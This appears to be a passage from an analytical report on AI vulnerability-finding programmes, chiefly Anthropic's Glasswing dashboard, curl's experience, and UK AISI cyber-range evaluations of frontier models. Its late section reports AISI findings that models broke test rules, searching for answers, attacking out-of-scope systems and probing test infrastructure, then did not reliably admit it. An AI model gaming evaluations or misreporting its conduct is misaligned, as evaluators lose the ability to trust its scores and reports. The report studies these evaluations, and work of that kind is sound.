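Of the 5,087 findings reported to maintainers, 1,862 came through the firms. Anthropic sent the other 3,225, nearly two-thirds of the total, directly and without an outside check. According to the dashboard, these may contain false positives. The reported findings are not a subset of the 6,009 valid ones, although the dashboard looks like a funnel.

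The firms confirmed 4,147 findings that they have not reported. Anthropic says many confirmed bugs remain unreported because of capacity limits. Others are presumably duplicates of bugs already reported.

Of 37,966 candidate findings, 6,009 were confirmed, the firms rejected 367, and they had not yet reviewed the remaining 31,590. The most common mistake is to divide the confirmed findings by all candidates, which gives 15.8% and wrongly suggests that five out of six findings were false. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) also divided by all candidates when it reported that "almost 13%" of 5,276 relevant vulnerabilities, or 4,866, had reached maintainers. The correct share is 92%. The magazine described the 5,276 as validated, but they include findings that Anthropic sent out unchecked.

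The last stages of the dashboard also need careful reading. A report counts as acknowledged even if the maintainer replies that it isn't a flaw. A patch counts if it comes after the report, even if the maintainer never replied, so some fixes may owe more to another researcher. A patch also doesn't protect users who haven't installed it.

The dashboard also lists 733 advisories: 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories. These don't represent 733 separate flaws, because one finding can have both a CVE record and a GitHub advisory. One wolfSSL finding has two CVE numbers, and a single GitHub advisory for the remote-desktop program FreeRDP covers three findings.

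### What the 94.2% includes

Anthropic calls the 94.2% its true positive rate. The firms count a finding as valid even if someone has already reported the bug or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because an attacker could rarely reach the faulty code.

A smaller test shows how much duplicates can matter. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that penetration testers checked 97 findings from an early version, all rated high or critical. They judged 85 fit to disclose, 11 real but duplicates, and one invalid. The scanner was right 99% of the time by the dashboard's definition, which counts duplicates as correct, but its success rate was 88% for a maintainer who wanted only new flaws.

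Patrick Garrity, who tracks Anthropic's results for the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, finds the 94.2% rate suspicious. Garrity (2026), in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, points out that the rate rose from 90.8% in May even as Anthropic marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrew 419. The rate could still rise because it counts duplicates as valid and reflects only the firms' verdicts. But Garrity is right that a maintainer's later rejection doesn't lower it. Anthropic calls the rate only one proxy for impact and says the number of patches is more reliable, though slower to appear.

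The rate also may not hold for the 31,590 candidates that the firms haven't reviewed, because Anthropic prioritizes findings that look high or critical. A dramatic crash is probably easier to confirm than a vague suspicion further down the list. The rate has not fallen so far as the firms have reviewed more, which is mildly reassuring, but they are still choosing serious-looking findings first, and newer models may be producing better candidates. Multiplying 37,966 by 94.2% to get 35,800 real flaws would therefore be as wrong as using the 15.8%.

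### The estimate of "nearly 3,900" serious flaws

Anthropic extrapolated more carefully in May. By then, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 open-source findings as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from the outside firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and agreed that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 findings, which gives about 3,870.

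This estimate is better than April's because it rests on 1,752 reports rather than 198 and removes findings that the reviewers thought less serious. If the reviewers had picked the 1,752 at random, the margin of error would be only about 120 flaws either way.

The findings checked so far probably weren't picked at random, since Anthropic's practice was to send the worst-looking reports first. The remaining 4,450 may therefore include more marginal cases. If they proved serious half as often as the checked ones, the total number of serious findings would be about 2,500. It could be lower still, because Anthropic later discovered that many of its reported findings were duplicates. The dashboard's later figures support the 90.6%, but they cover findings of every severity, so they can't be used to check the 62.4%.

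A count between 2,000 and 4,000 seems plausible. Only the 1,094 figure needed no extrapolation, and even that relies on the judgment of reviewers Anthropic had hired, made before most maintainers had given theirs.

### Severity

Maintainers have given vulnerability findings much lower severity ratings than Claude has. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ratings for findings that both had assessed by September. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

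Flaws that Claude rated serious make up nine-tenths of Garrity's sample because Anthropic reports the serious-looking findings first. In May, Mythos Preview rated only 27% of its candidates high or critical. The reporting order also explains part of the gap between assessors' ratings. When one assessor's highest ratings decide which cases go forward, a second assessor will usually rate some of them lower, even if neither is biased.

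However, the gap could be wider across all the reports than Garrity found. Maintainers typically record a severity in a published security advisory, so the comparison omits many flaws they thought too minor for an advisory.

The outside firms now seem to agree with Claude's severity ratings far more often. The November dashboard compares the firms' ratings with Claude's for 1,868 findings. Claude had rated 1,430 of them high or critical, and the firms upheld 1,373 of those ratings, or 96%. In May, reviewers had upheld only 62.4%. Better ratings by newer models may explain some of the increase, but the two samples also differ. The May figure covers every serious-looking finding that the reviewers had checked. The November comparison covers only findings on the ledger, Anthropic's public list of flaws that it has reported or plans to report, and a finding that a firm has downgraded is less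 likely to appear there.

Even in the November sample, the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 "critical" ratings and moved 110 down to "high". Security teams often reserve emergency procedures for critical flaws, so the difference between the two ratings could determine whether engineers work through the weekend.

Anthropic's explanation is that Claude rates a flaw before any maintainer has commented and without information about each project's severity rules. One project may call a flaw critical when another would call it low. The explanation is reasonable, but outsiders can't test it properly. The ledger gives each rating without the underlying scores, such as how much access an attacker would need (Garrity, 2026, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*).

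### VulnCheck's outside counts

VulnCheck has tried to count Anthropic's results from public records, starting eight days after the Mythos announcement. It searched every CVE record for the word "Anthropic" and found 75 matches. Of these, 35 concerned flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in products connected to them. The other 40 credited Anthropic or its collaborators, but 22 of those were Firefox flaws published in February, before Mythos was publicly known. Only one, the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased, was explicitly tied to Glasswing.

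A week after launch, the count of one accurately described the public record but was a poor measure of what the model had found. Most disclosure windows had barely opened, and the organisations that issue CVE numbers fill in the credits field in different ways, so the count was compatible with either success or failure.

By November, Garrity had found 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published so far that year. The count is useful because Garrity also drew on records outside Anthropic's control, including advisories and changes to the Linux kernel. It is a minimum, since some fixed flaws never get a CVE. The percentage is less useful because it compares one company's credited finds with those of the whole industry, and it doesn't indicate how serious the flaws were or how difficult they were to find.

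Garrity's most quoted figure is the 217 findings marked "fixed" in the ledger. The dashboard lists 629 patched flaws. Both numbers come from Anthropic and have the same date. Cornelißen checked them and treats the 217 as part of the 629, which would leave 412 flaws with a patch but no "fixed" label.

Anthropic doesn't directly explain the difference, but a delay in publication is one likely reason. Anthropic reveals a finding's details only when its disclosure window closes, and in June its policy was generally to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. If Anthropic labels a finding "fixed" only when it publishes the details, recent patches would be missing from the 217.

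But delay can't explain the whole gap. Garrity's September post recorded 421 patched flaws on the dashboard and 202 marked as fixed in the ledger. Eight weeks later, most of those 421 should have passed a 45-day wait, but the ledger's count had risen to only 217. Slow record-keeping probably contributed. The ledger wasn't updated for roughly its first three months, and in September its separate lists of CVEs and GitHub advisories didn't match the main one. Garrity suspects that Anthropic compiles it with AI and reviews it too little.

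The ledger is a bad measure of progress. Garrity wrote in November that Anthropic had recorded just 15 more fixes in two months, and told Infosecurity's readers that fixes had "stalled". Over the same period, the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208. The dashboard's figure of 629 is the better count of repaired flaws, while the ledger shows how many repairs outsiders can inspect through Anthropic's own records.

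Most entries in Anthropic's ledger show only a digital fingerprint, a date, a status and severity ratings, without naming the software, so Garrity is wrong to say that Anthropic has made 7,349 findings public. In the ledger, "duplicate" means that Anthropic found the same bug twice. If someone outside already knew of the bug, Anthropic marks the entry as withdrawn. The jump in duplicates therefore doesn't prove, as Garrity claims, that other researchers are finding the flaws while Anthropic holds them back.

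Some evidence still supports Garrity's underlying worry. In September, 18 of the findings Anthropic had revealed turned out to have been patched before Anthropic reported them.

Anthropic itself corrected its counts for duplicates, explaining in its notes to the November update that three totals fell, including the total reported to maintainers, because many reported findings repeated others. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Anthropic as having sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers by 8 October, while the November dashboard shows 3,225. The drop of about 1,700 is close to the number of findings that Anthropic newly marked as duplicates, so most of the duplicates were probably among the unverified reports. That would make about a third of those reports redundant. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but maintainers had already received the reports.

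### What happened at curl

The fullest account from a maintainer is by Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet with more than 20 billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) writes that he accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview, waited for weeks, and eventually let someone else run the model and send him the results. The report arrived on 6 May and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of code.

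The curl security team spent several hours on the five reported vulnerabilities and accepted one, which it rated low severity. Three were false positives because they described limitations that curl's documentation already mentions, and the team judged the fifth to be "just a bug". The report also clearly described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". He saw no sign that it found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools, which had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. He added that he could speak for only one codebase, that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find, and that any project that hadn't yet used AI tools would probably find a huge number of flaws.

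Those qualifications matter because Mozilla had just credited the same model with 271 bugs in Firefox. In Elektroniktidningen's *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl*, Stenberg said he didn't know enough to explain the difference. The magazine suggested that Firefox is much larger, that Mozilla may have run many more scans, and that curl had few bugs left. If any of these is true, finding one flaw in curl is weak evidence about the model's general ability.

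Later events suggest that curl still had flaws. On 24 August, Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's Codex Security returned an empty list. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, reports that AISLE's system then produced 29 reports, which led to six CVEs. AISLE sells that system, and a fair comparison would need equal budgets and instructions. Even so, an empty list from one tool doesn't mean that the code has no flaws. The curl release of 14 October fixed 22 vulnerabilities, and one was significant enough that Stenberg and his colleagues brought the date forward.

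Curl joined OSS Scanner at the end of October. On 5 November, as Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, an automated email announced 45 security vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low, along with 23 ordinary bugs. The maintainers reached these verdicts on the 45:

| Verdict by curl's maintainers | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
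| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

The scanner identified a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), close to the dashboard's 94.2%, but it identified a vulnerability in 11%. A vendor could advertise the first figure and a critic could publish the second, both using the same email as their source. Stenberg calls the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to describe bugs as vulnerabilities.

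The 11% is not a general success rate either. Curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 bugs might have qualified a year earlier. Anthropic had rated nearly all of the flaws low, so this batch is poor evidence about findings it rates critical. Garrity cited curl's interim results, 19 rejections among the first 34 reports, as a reason to doubt the true positive rate. But the outside firms never reviewed these reports, which arrived three days after the dashboard's last update.

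Other maintainers have had better experiences. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, told Help Net Security that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better. He found reports with a working exploit especially helpful because an engineer can check them immediately.

### Why so few flaws have patches

In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it was strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. He also objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic had offered some explanations two weeks earlier, which can now be tested against the November figures.

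It pointed out that most reports were still early in the 90-day disclosure window. That was a good answer in May but is weak now. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports by 22 May, more than five months before the latest update. Even if all 629 patches belonged to those early reports, about 60% of them would still have no known fix, unless many have since turned out to be duplicates. The overall share of reports patched has doubled from 6% to 12%, but more time alone has not been enough to get most of them fixed.

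Anthropic also said its count missed some fixes. When maintainers patch a flaw without publishing an advisory, the company has to look for the patch itself, using Claude. The true number of repaired flaws is therefore probably above 629, though nobody has estimated by how much.

The explanation for low patch rates that has held up best is a shortage of people. Anthropic calls human review the limiting step in its own process, and says that a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average. Several maintainers told the company that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. By contrast, business customers using Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. They were fixing their own code, whereas open-source projects often depend on volunteers. Anthropic gives no severities or outside checks for the 2,100, but the comparison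 suggests that a low patch rate is not in itself a sign that the flaws are false.

In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk from October, Stenberg (2026) says that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. At one working day each, the 5,087 reports on the dashboard would take about 23 person-years, spread over 680 projects. Better reports don't necessarily reduce the load, because plausible ones take longer to judge than obvious nonsense. Maintainers can't simply discard them either. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) says that AI-assisted reports are now typically accurate, though far too long, and that ignoring real flaws would betray curl's users.

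Several researchers may also run similar tools on the same code. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the traffic-management program HAProxy, wrote in a LinkedIn discussion quoted in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* that maintainers are gradually ceasing to keep flaws secret when widely available tools can find them, because someone else may publish them the next day. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues. This lets volunteers help check the reports, but it also lets attackers read about a minor flaw before the fix is ready.

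Anthropic has tried to relieve the pressure with money. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* lists $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and a new fund of $35 million in Claude credits. The credits pay for work that Claude can do, but a maintainer still has to decide whether a bug matters to the project.

The number of candidates that had not reached maintainers rose from about 21,400 in May to 32,900 in November. OSS Scanner avoids the shortage of reviewers by sending its reports without human review, which leaves the checking to the maintainers who sign up. Anthropic says the service is for teams that can already keep up with verified serious reports. Yet curl, which has one of the better-organised security teams in open source, may leave if the findings stay so trivial. Eleven of the bugs from its November batch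 were still open two weeks later.

The scanner's unchecked findings also have no 90-day deadline. This is fairer to maintainers, who didn't choose how many findings they receive, but a company that depends on their software may wait indefinitely to hear about a real flaw among those findings.

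## How much do tests on simulated networks say about a real one?

To take over a company's network, an attacker has to combine software flaws with stolen passwords and careless settings, move from machine to machine, and recover when a step fails. Even an accurate count of software flaws isn't enough to judge whether a model could do this. Evaluators test it on imitation networks, since few companies would let an AI model attack their real ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked AI hacking ability since 2023, published a series of results from such tests between April and December 2026.

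### Flags and ranges

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the evaluator hides a string of characters (the flag) in a system that has a weakness. The model passes if it exploits the weakness and returns the flag, which a program can check. AISI has about 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit a technical person who knows little about security, and the hardest usually require at least ten years' experience. Before April 2025, no model could solve the hardest tasks. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

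Each CTF tests a skill in isolation. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put tasks in sequence or deal with their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the operational risk. They seem more likely to overestimate it, because a test that hides these failures makes a model look more capable than it is.

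A cyber range is a simulated network that the model must attack from start to finish. AISI's range The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network). The attack takes 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

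The people who built these ranges put in vulnerabilities that form a chain, so there is always a way through, whereas a real network may not have one.

AISI reports how many runs reach the end and how many steps the model completes on average. The average is often more informative, because a model that always stalls at step 30 and one that always stalls at step 3 both have a completion rate of zero, though the first should worry a company much more.

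### What moves a score

AISI's ranges start with the attacker inside the network, so the completion rate is the chance of success once inside. If an attacker had a 10% chance of getting in and the model then succeeded 60% of the time, the whole attack would succeed 6% of the time. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a way to measure part of this head start. The consultancy scores how far a model gets through the same attack with and without login credentials.

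The token budget limits how long the model can work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models much larger budgets than testers normally allow. On AISI's CTFs, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. Of the other two, Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the limit of its ability, and a newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score.

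A failure at the limit may therefore mean only that the model ran out of budget. The budgets are also cheap by a criminal group's standards. A 100-million-token run on a range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Low limits also hide differences between models, because newer ones benefit more from extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores across a range of budgets, which would let a security leader look up the result for the kind of attacker the company expects.

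Government testers switch safeguards off, as developers often do in their own capability tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, notes that the public versions of the models it tests this way keep their safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* describes similarly "deliberately permissive conditions". The resulting score measures what an attacker could do with an unrestricted model. It overstates what a member of the public who has to get past the filters could do, and the capability test can't show by how much.

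That protection weakens as open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, catch up with closed ones. AISI found that the best open-weight models it tested in mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, and that refusals barely slowed its tests. It warned that this gap might not predict how soon open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

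AISI's earlier ranges also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a noisy attack scored as well as a stealthy one. For this reason, RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations should include active defenders.

Real defenders don't always notice an attack, though. CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, described how its human red team attacked a federal organisation. The team got into the Windows network through phishing, found unsecured administrator credentials, took over the domain and moved on to a partner organisation. The defenders detected none of this during the first phase. One case can't show how common such lapses are, but for an organisation like that one, a simulated network without defenders is a fairly realistic test.

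### From 3 in 10 to 6 in 10

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview didn't complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks on its own once it had access. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

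AISI published its next results in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. It was the first model to complete both. AISI had received this version after its first round of tests, which probably explains why Axios wrote that Mythos was improving on its own.

The completion rate on The Last Ones had doubled, but with only ten runs of each version, luck could account for much of the change. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For *n* runs with an observed success rate *p*, and with *z* = 1.96, the interval is:

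(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With 3 successes in 10, the interval is 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%. With 6 in 10, it is 0.572 ± 0.260, or about 31% to 83%. The intervals overlap between 31% and 60%, so both versions could have had the same true success rate.

Two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is real, so a more direct check is to deal out the nine successes at random among the 20 runs. The two groups of ten would then differ by at least as much as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. So the doubling by itself is weak evidence of improvement. The Cooling Tower result strengthens that evidence, because the newer version completed a range that no model had completed before.

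AISI would need about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%. Smaller differences deserve even less attention. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's May figure was 3 of 10, a difference too small to justify changing any plans.

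The interval also covers only repeated attempts on the same network. A thousand runs on The Last Ones would give a very precise success rate for that network, but no information about how the model would do on one built differently.

A low success rate per run also isn't very reassuring if the attacker can try again. At 30% per run, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, though, the attempts wouldn't be independent, because the first failure might alert the defenders.

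### How fast the scores are rising

AISI also expresses its CTF results as time horizons. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task, which makes old and new models comparable but understates what the new ones can do.

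In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. In a year, the time horizon would grow to about 2.8 times its length at the first rate and about 5.9 times at the second. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, working with ten security professionals, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of software tasks that models can complete, imply 4.2 months. The two groups used different tasks and success thresholds, so their rough agreement is stronger evidence than either estimate alone.

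Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than AISI's trend predicted, as Mythos Preview also did on Epoch AI's combined index. But AISI could no longer measure by how much, because its suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and none longer than 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time within the token limit, and GPT-5.5 solved five. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models marked a new trend or an isolated jump.

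A time horizon measures progress, but it is a poor measure of danger to a particular company. A model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything an intruder does in eight hours, because the test tasks are self-contained puzzles with no defenders. A security leader can still use the doubling time to decide how long a test result stays useful. If ability doubles every four to six months, a board paper that relies on a year-old evaluation describes models whose time horizons were a quarter to an eighth of today's.

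### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two had completed it.

The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range has three separately administered Windows environments, for the corporate, management and research parts of the business. Its defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection software that automatically blocks suspicious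 activity on each machine.

The biggest change from The Last Ones is that nobody planted a route through the network. The models received a machine with network access but no login credentials for the Windows environments. Their one objective was to recover the scrambled form of the main administrator's password in the research environment, and they had to work out everything else themselves. AISI saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools in a way no model had on AISI's earlier ranges.

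| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The five-hour figure in Engadget's headline comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median is a better guide to a typical attempt.

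Small samples matter much less here, because the Wilson interval for 12 successes in 12 runs is 76% to 100%, well above any success rate compatible with repeated failure. However, a run counts as a success only if it is completed, so GPT-5.6 Sol might have got most of the way each time and still scored zero. The jump from no successes to complete success may therefore exaggerate the difference in skill.

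The result also depends heavily on the token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 50 million, its limit for CTFs, it would have recorded at least half of these successes as failures.

AISI attached a long list of caveats. Several describe conditions that were easier than those at a well-run company:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.
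- The range had automated endpoint protection but no security operations centre, the team that monitors a network for intruders, and neither people nor AI responded to incidents.
- AISI had switched off virtualization-based security, including Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well with the software that simulated the network.
- The systems' patches dated from before September 2026.
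- A misconfigured router let a model disguise its traffic as coming from inside the network. It could then reach protected services and the servers that control Windows accounts without first taking over the outward-facing machines.

The router error is the most serious flaw in the test, because it meant the models didn't have to break in from outside. AISI describes their actual starting position as "assumed compromise", although they still had no credentials. It plans to strengthen the separation between sections of the network and test one starting position outside and one inside. Until it does, Zero Energy is evidence about what happens after an intruder gets in. The error probably doesn't explain why the Astra models succeeded, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and failed every time.

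The network also differed from a typical real one. It was small, had no real users or accumulated old systems, and ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations use cloud services to manage logins. The models only had to take control of an administrator account. That usually gives an attacker the means to steal data or shut systems down, but the models didn't have to do either, or to stay hidden afterwards.

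AISI also explains why it regards the results as a minimum. Better software around the model, a larger budget or a human to steer it could all improve performance, and AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also said the range may be more secure than many real networks. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of UK companies' networks on their own. The NCSC advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

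That judgement seems about right, because one simulated network isn't enough to support it and the NCSC also draws as much on what it knows of ordinary companies. Infosecurity Magazine's claim that the results show the Astra models are far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths is harder to support. It relies on Mythos Preview's results from The Last Ones, a different and easier range with a planted route, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

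### Irregular's "fully hardened" targets

Three months earlier, Irregular had found no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target. Its test, FrontierCyber, uses current software and hardware that anyone can buy or download. Irregular sets an objective for each product and plants no flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these results:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
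|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Irregular sorted the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty. The predictions were imperfect, since Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones. The Elite result still shows a limit that neither model passed.

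Irregular gives the model one product and one objective, so the attempt fails if the model can't find a flaw in that product. AISI tests it on a simulated network, where an attacker can choose among many routes, including careless settings and trust between systems. Even if each of a company's products would resist Astra alone, the way they are connected could let it in.

The word "hardened" may also mean different things in the two tests. Zero Energy had strong security controls by the standards of ordinary companies, but it lacked Credential Guard and recent patches, and its router let through traffic it should have blocked. Irregular doesn't say what counts as "fully hardened", so its standard may be stricter. At least one of Astra's successes on FrontierCyber was against a common browser with its sandbox off, as in Anthropic's Firefox test. Astra found a previously unknown flaw in the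 browser and ran its own code there.

Irregular's finding doesn't prove that hardened products are safe from Astra either. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes an attack on a hardened browser in which the model escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. Irregular's result covers only what Astra managed under Irregular's conditions. A security leader can conclude that hardening still makes attacks considerably harder, but not that it makes them impossible.

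The evasion scores may matter most to a company with a good security team. Astra made almost no progress over GPT-5.6 Sol at evasion, though it improved on every other group of tasks where there was room to, except the Elite challenges. Zero Energy didn't test whether a model could get past people who are watching. Both sets of results therefore fit a model that reliably takes over unwatched networks but gets caught on watched ones about as often as its predecessor. A test of the Astra models against a live security team could confirm this, but nobody has published one yet.

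### When the model breaks the rules

Anyone relying on a score also assumes that the model solved the task it was given. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five models it examined sometimes broke the rules of its cyber tests. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or the rules forbid it, whether or not the model intended to deceive. Typical cases included searching the internet for a solution, attacking a system other than the target, and probing the test software for the answer.

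The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Mythos Preview broke the rules in 7.8% of runs, Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.4 in 14.1% (67 of 475). More capable models did not consistently break the rules more often. AISI used an AI monitor to find these cases and treats the rates as minimums, because the monitor may have missed some.

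If evaluators don't catch a successful shortcut, the score is too high. Suppose a model solved 300 of 475 tasks, or 63%, but broke the rules in 67 of those solutions. The correct score would be 233 of 475, or 49%. That is a worst case, since many attempts to break the rules fail. AISI staff read the transcripts behind its published capability results, and AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful shortcut has inflated those results. However, GPT-5.6 Sol's rule-breaking significantly affected METR's evaluation of the model.

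Checking for shortcuts is slow because it has no easy substitute. When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, they didn't reliably admit to breaking the rules, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning didn't help much either, since Opus 4.7 produced none for 87% of the actions in question. A vendor's report that gives a success rate therefore deserves less trust if it doesn't explain how anyone checked for shortcuts.

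Removing these runs also discards evidence that is useful to defenders, because real attackers don't have to stay within a test's scope and can benefit from attacking an unexpected system. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it, and the model tried to reach AISI's test infrastructure from an outside service. The attempt failed and set off a security alert. It did not help solve the task, but it is evidence of persistence that a company would not want in an intruder.

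AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, so the models couldn't look up solutions or attack outside systems. This made it a cleaner test of skill, but it also took away resources that a real attacker would have.

### Applying a range result to one company

The table lists the most important conditions and, for each, the question a company would have to ask about its own network. "Too high" means the test overstates the danger to that company, and "too low" means it understates the danger.

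| Condition in the test | Matching condition in the company | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| The model starts inside the network | How easily could an outsider get in through phishing, stolen passwords or exposed systems? | Too high for a complete attack; small once an intruder is in |
| Safeguards are off | Could likely attackers get an equally strong model without safeguards? | Too high for users of the public version; small once open-weight models catch up |
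| Nobody responds to alerts | Who acts on an alert at night, and how soon? | Too high if someone isolates machines within hours; small if alerts wait |
| Credential protection is off and patches are old | Does every machine have current patches and credential protection? | Too high if so; too low if the company is further behind |
| A router error exposes internal systems | Has anyone tested whether the network's sections are really separate? | Too high if the separation holds |
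| The network is small and tidy | How many old systems, unused accounts and links to partners are there? | Probably too low, though a large network may slow an attacker down |
| There are no cloud services | Where does the company manage its logins? | Unknown, because the attack would be different |
| The goal is one administrator password | What would do most harm: theft, encryption or an outage? | Too high if the attacker needs much more than that; too low if less is enough |
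| Tokens are limited and no human helps | How much money and skill would an attacker spend on this company? | Too low for a serious attacker |
| Evaluators discard runs that break the rules | None: attackers have no rules to follow | Too low |
| The model dates from the time of the test | Which stronger models have come out since? | Too low, increasingly so over time |

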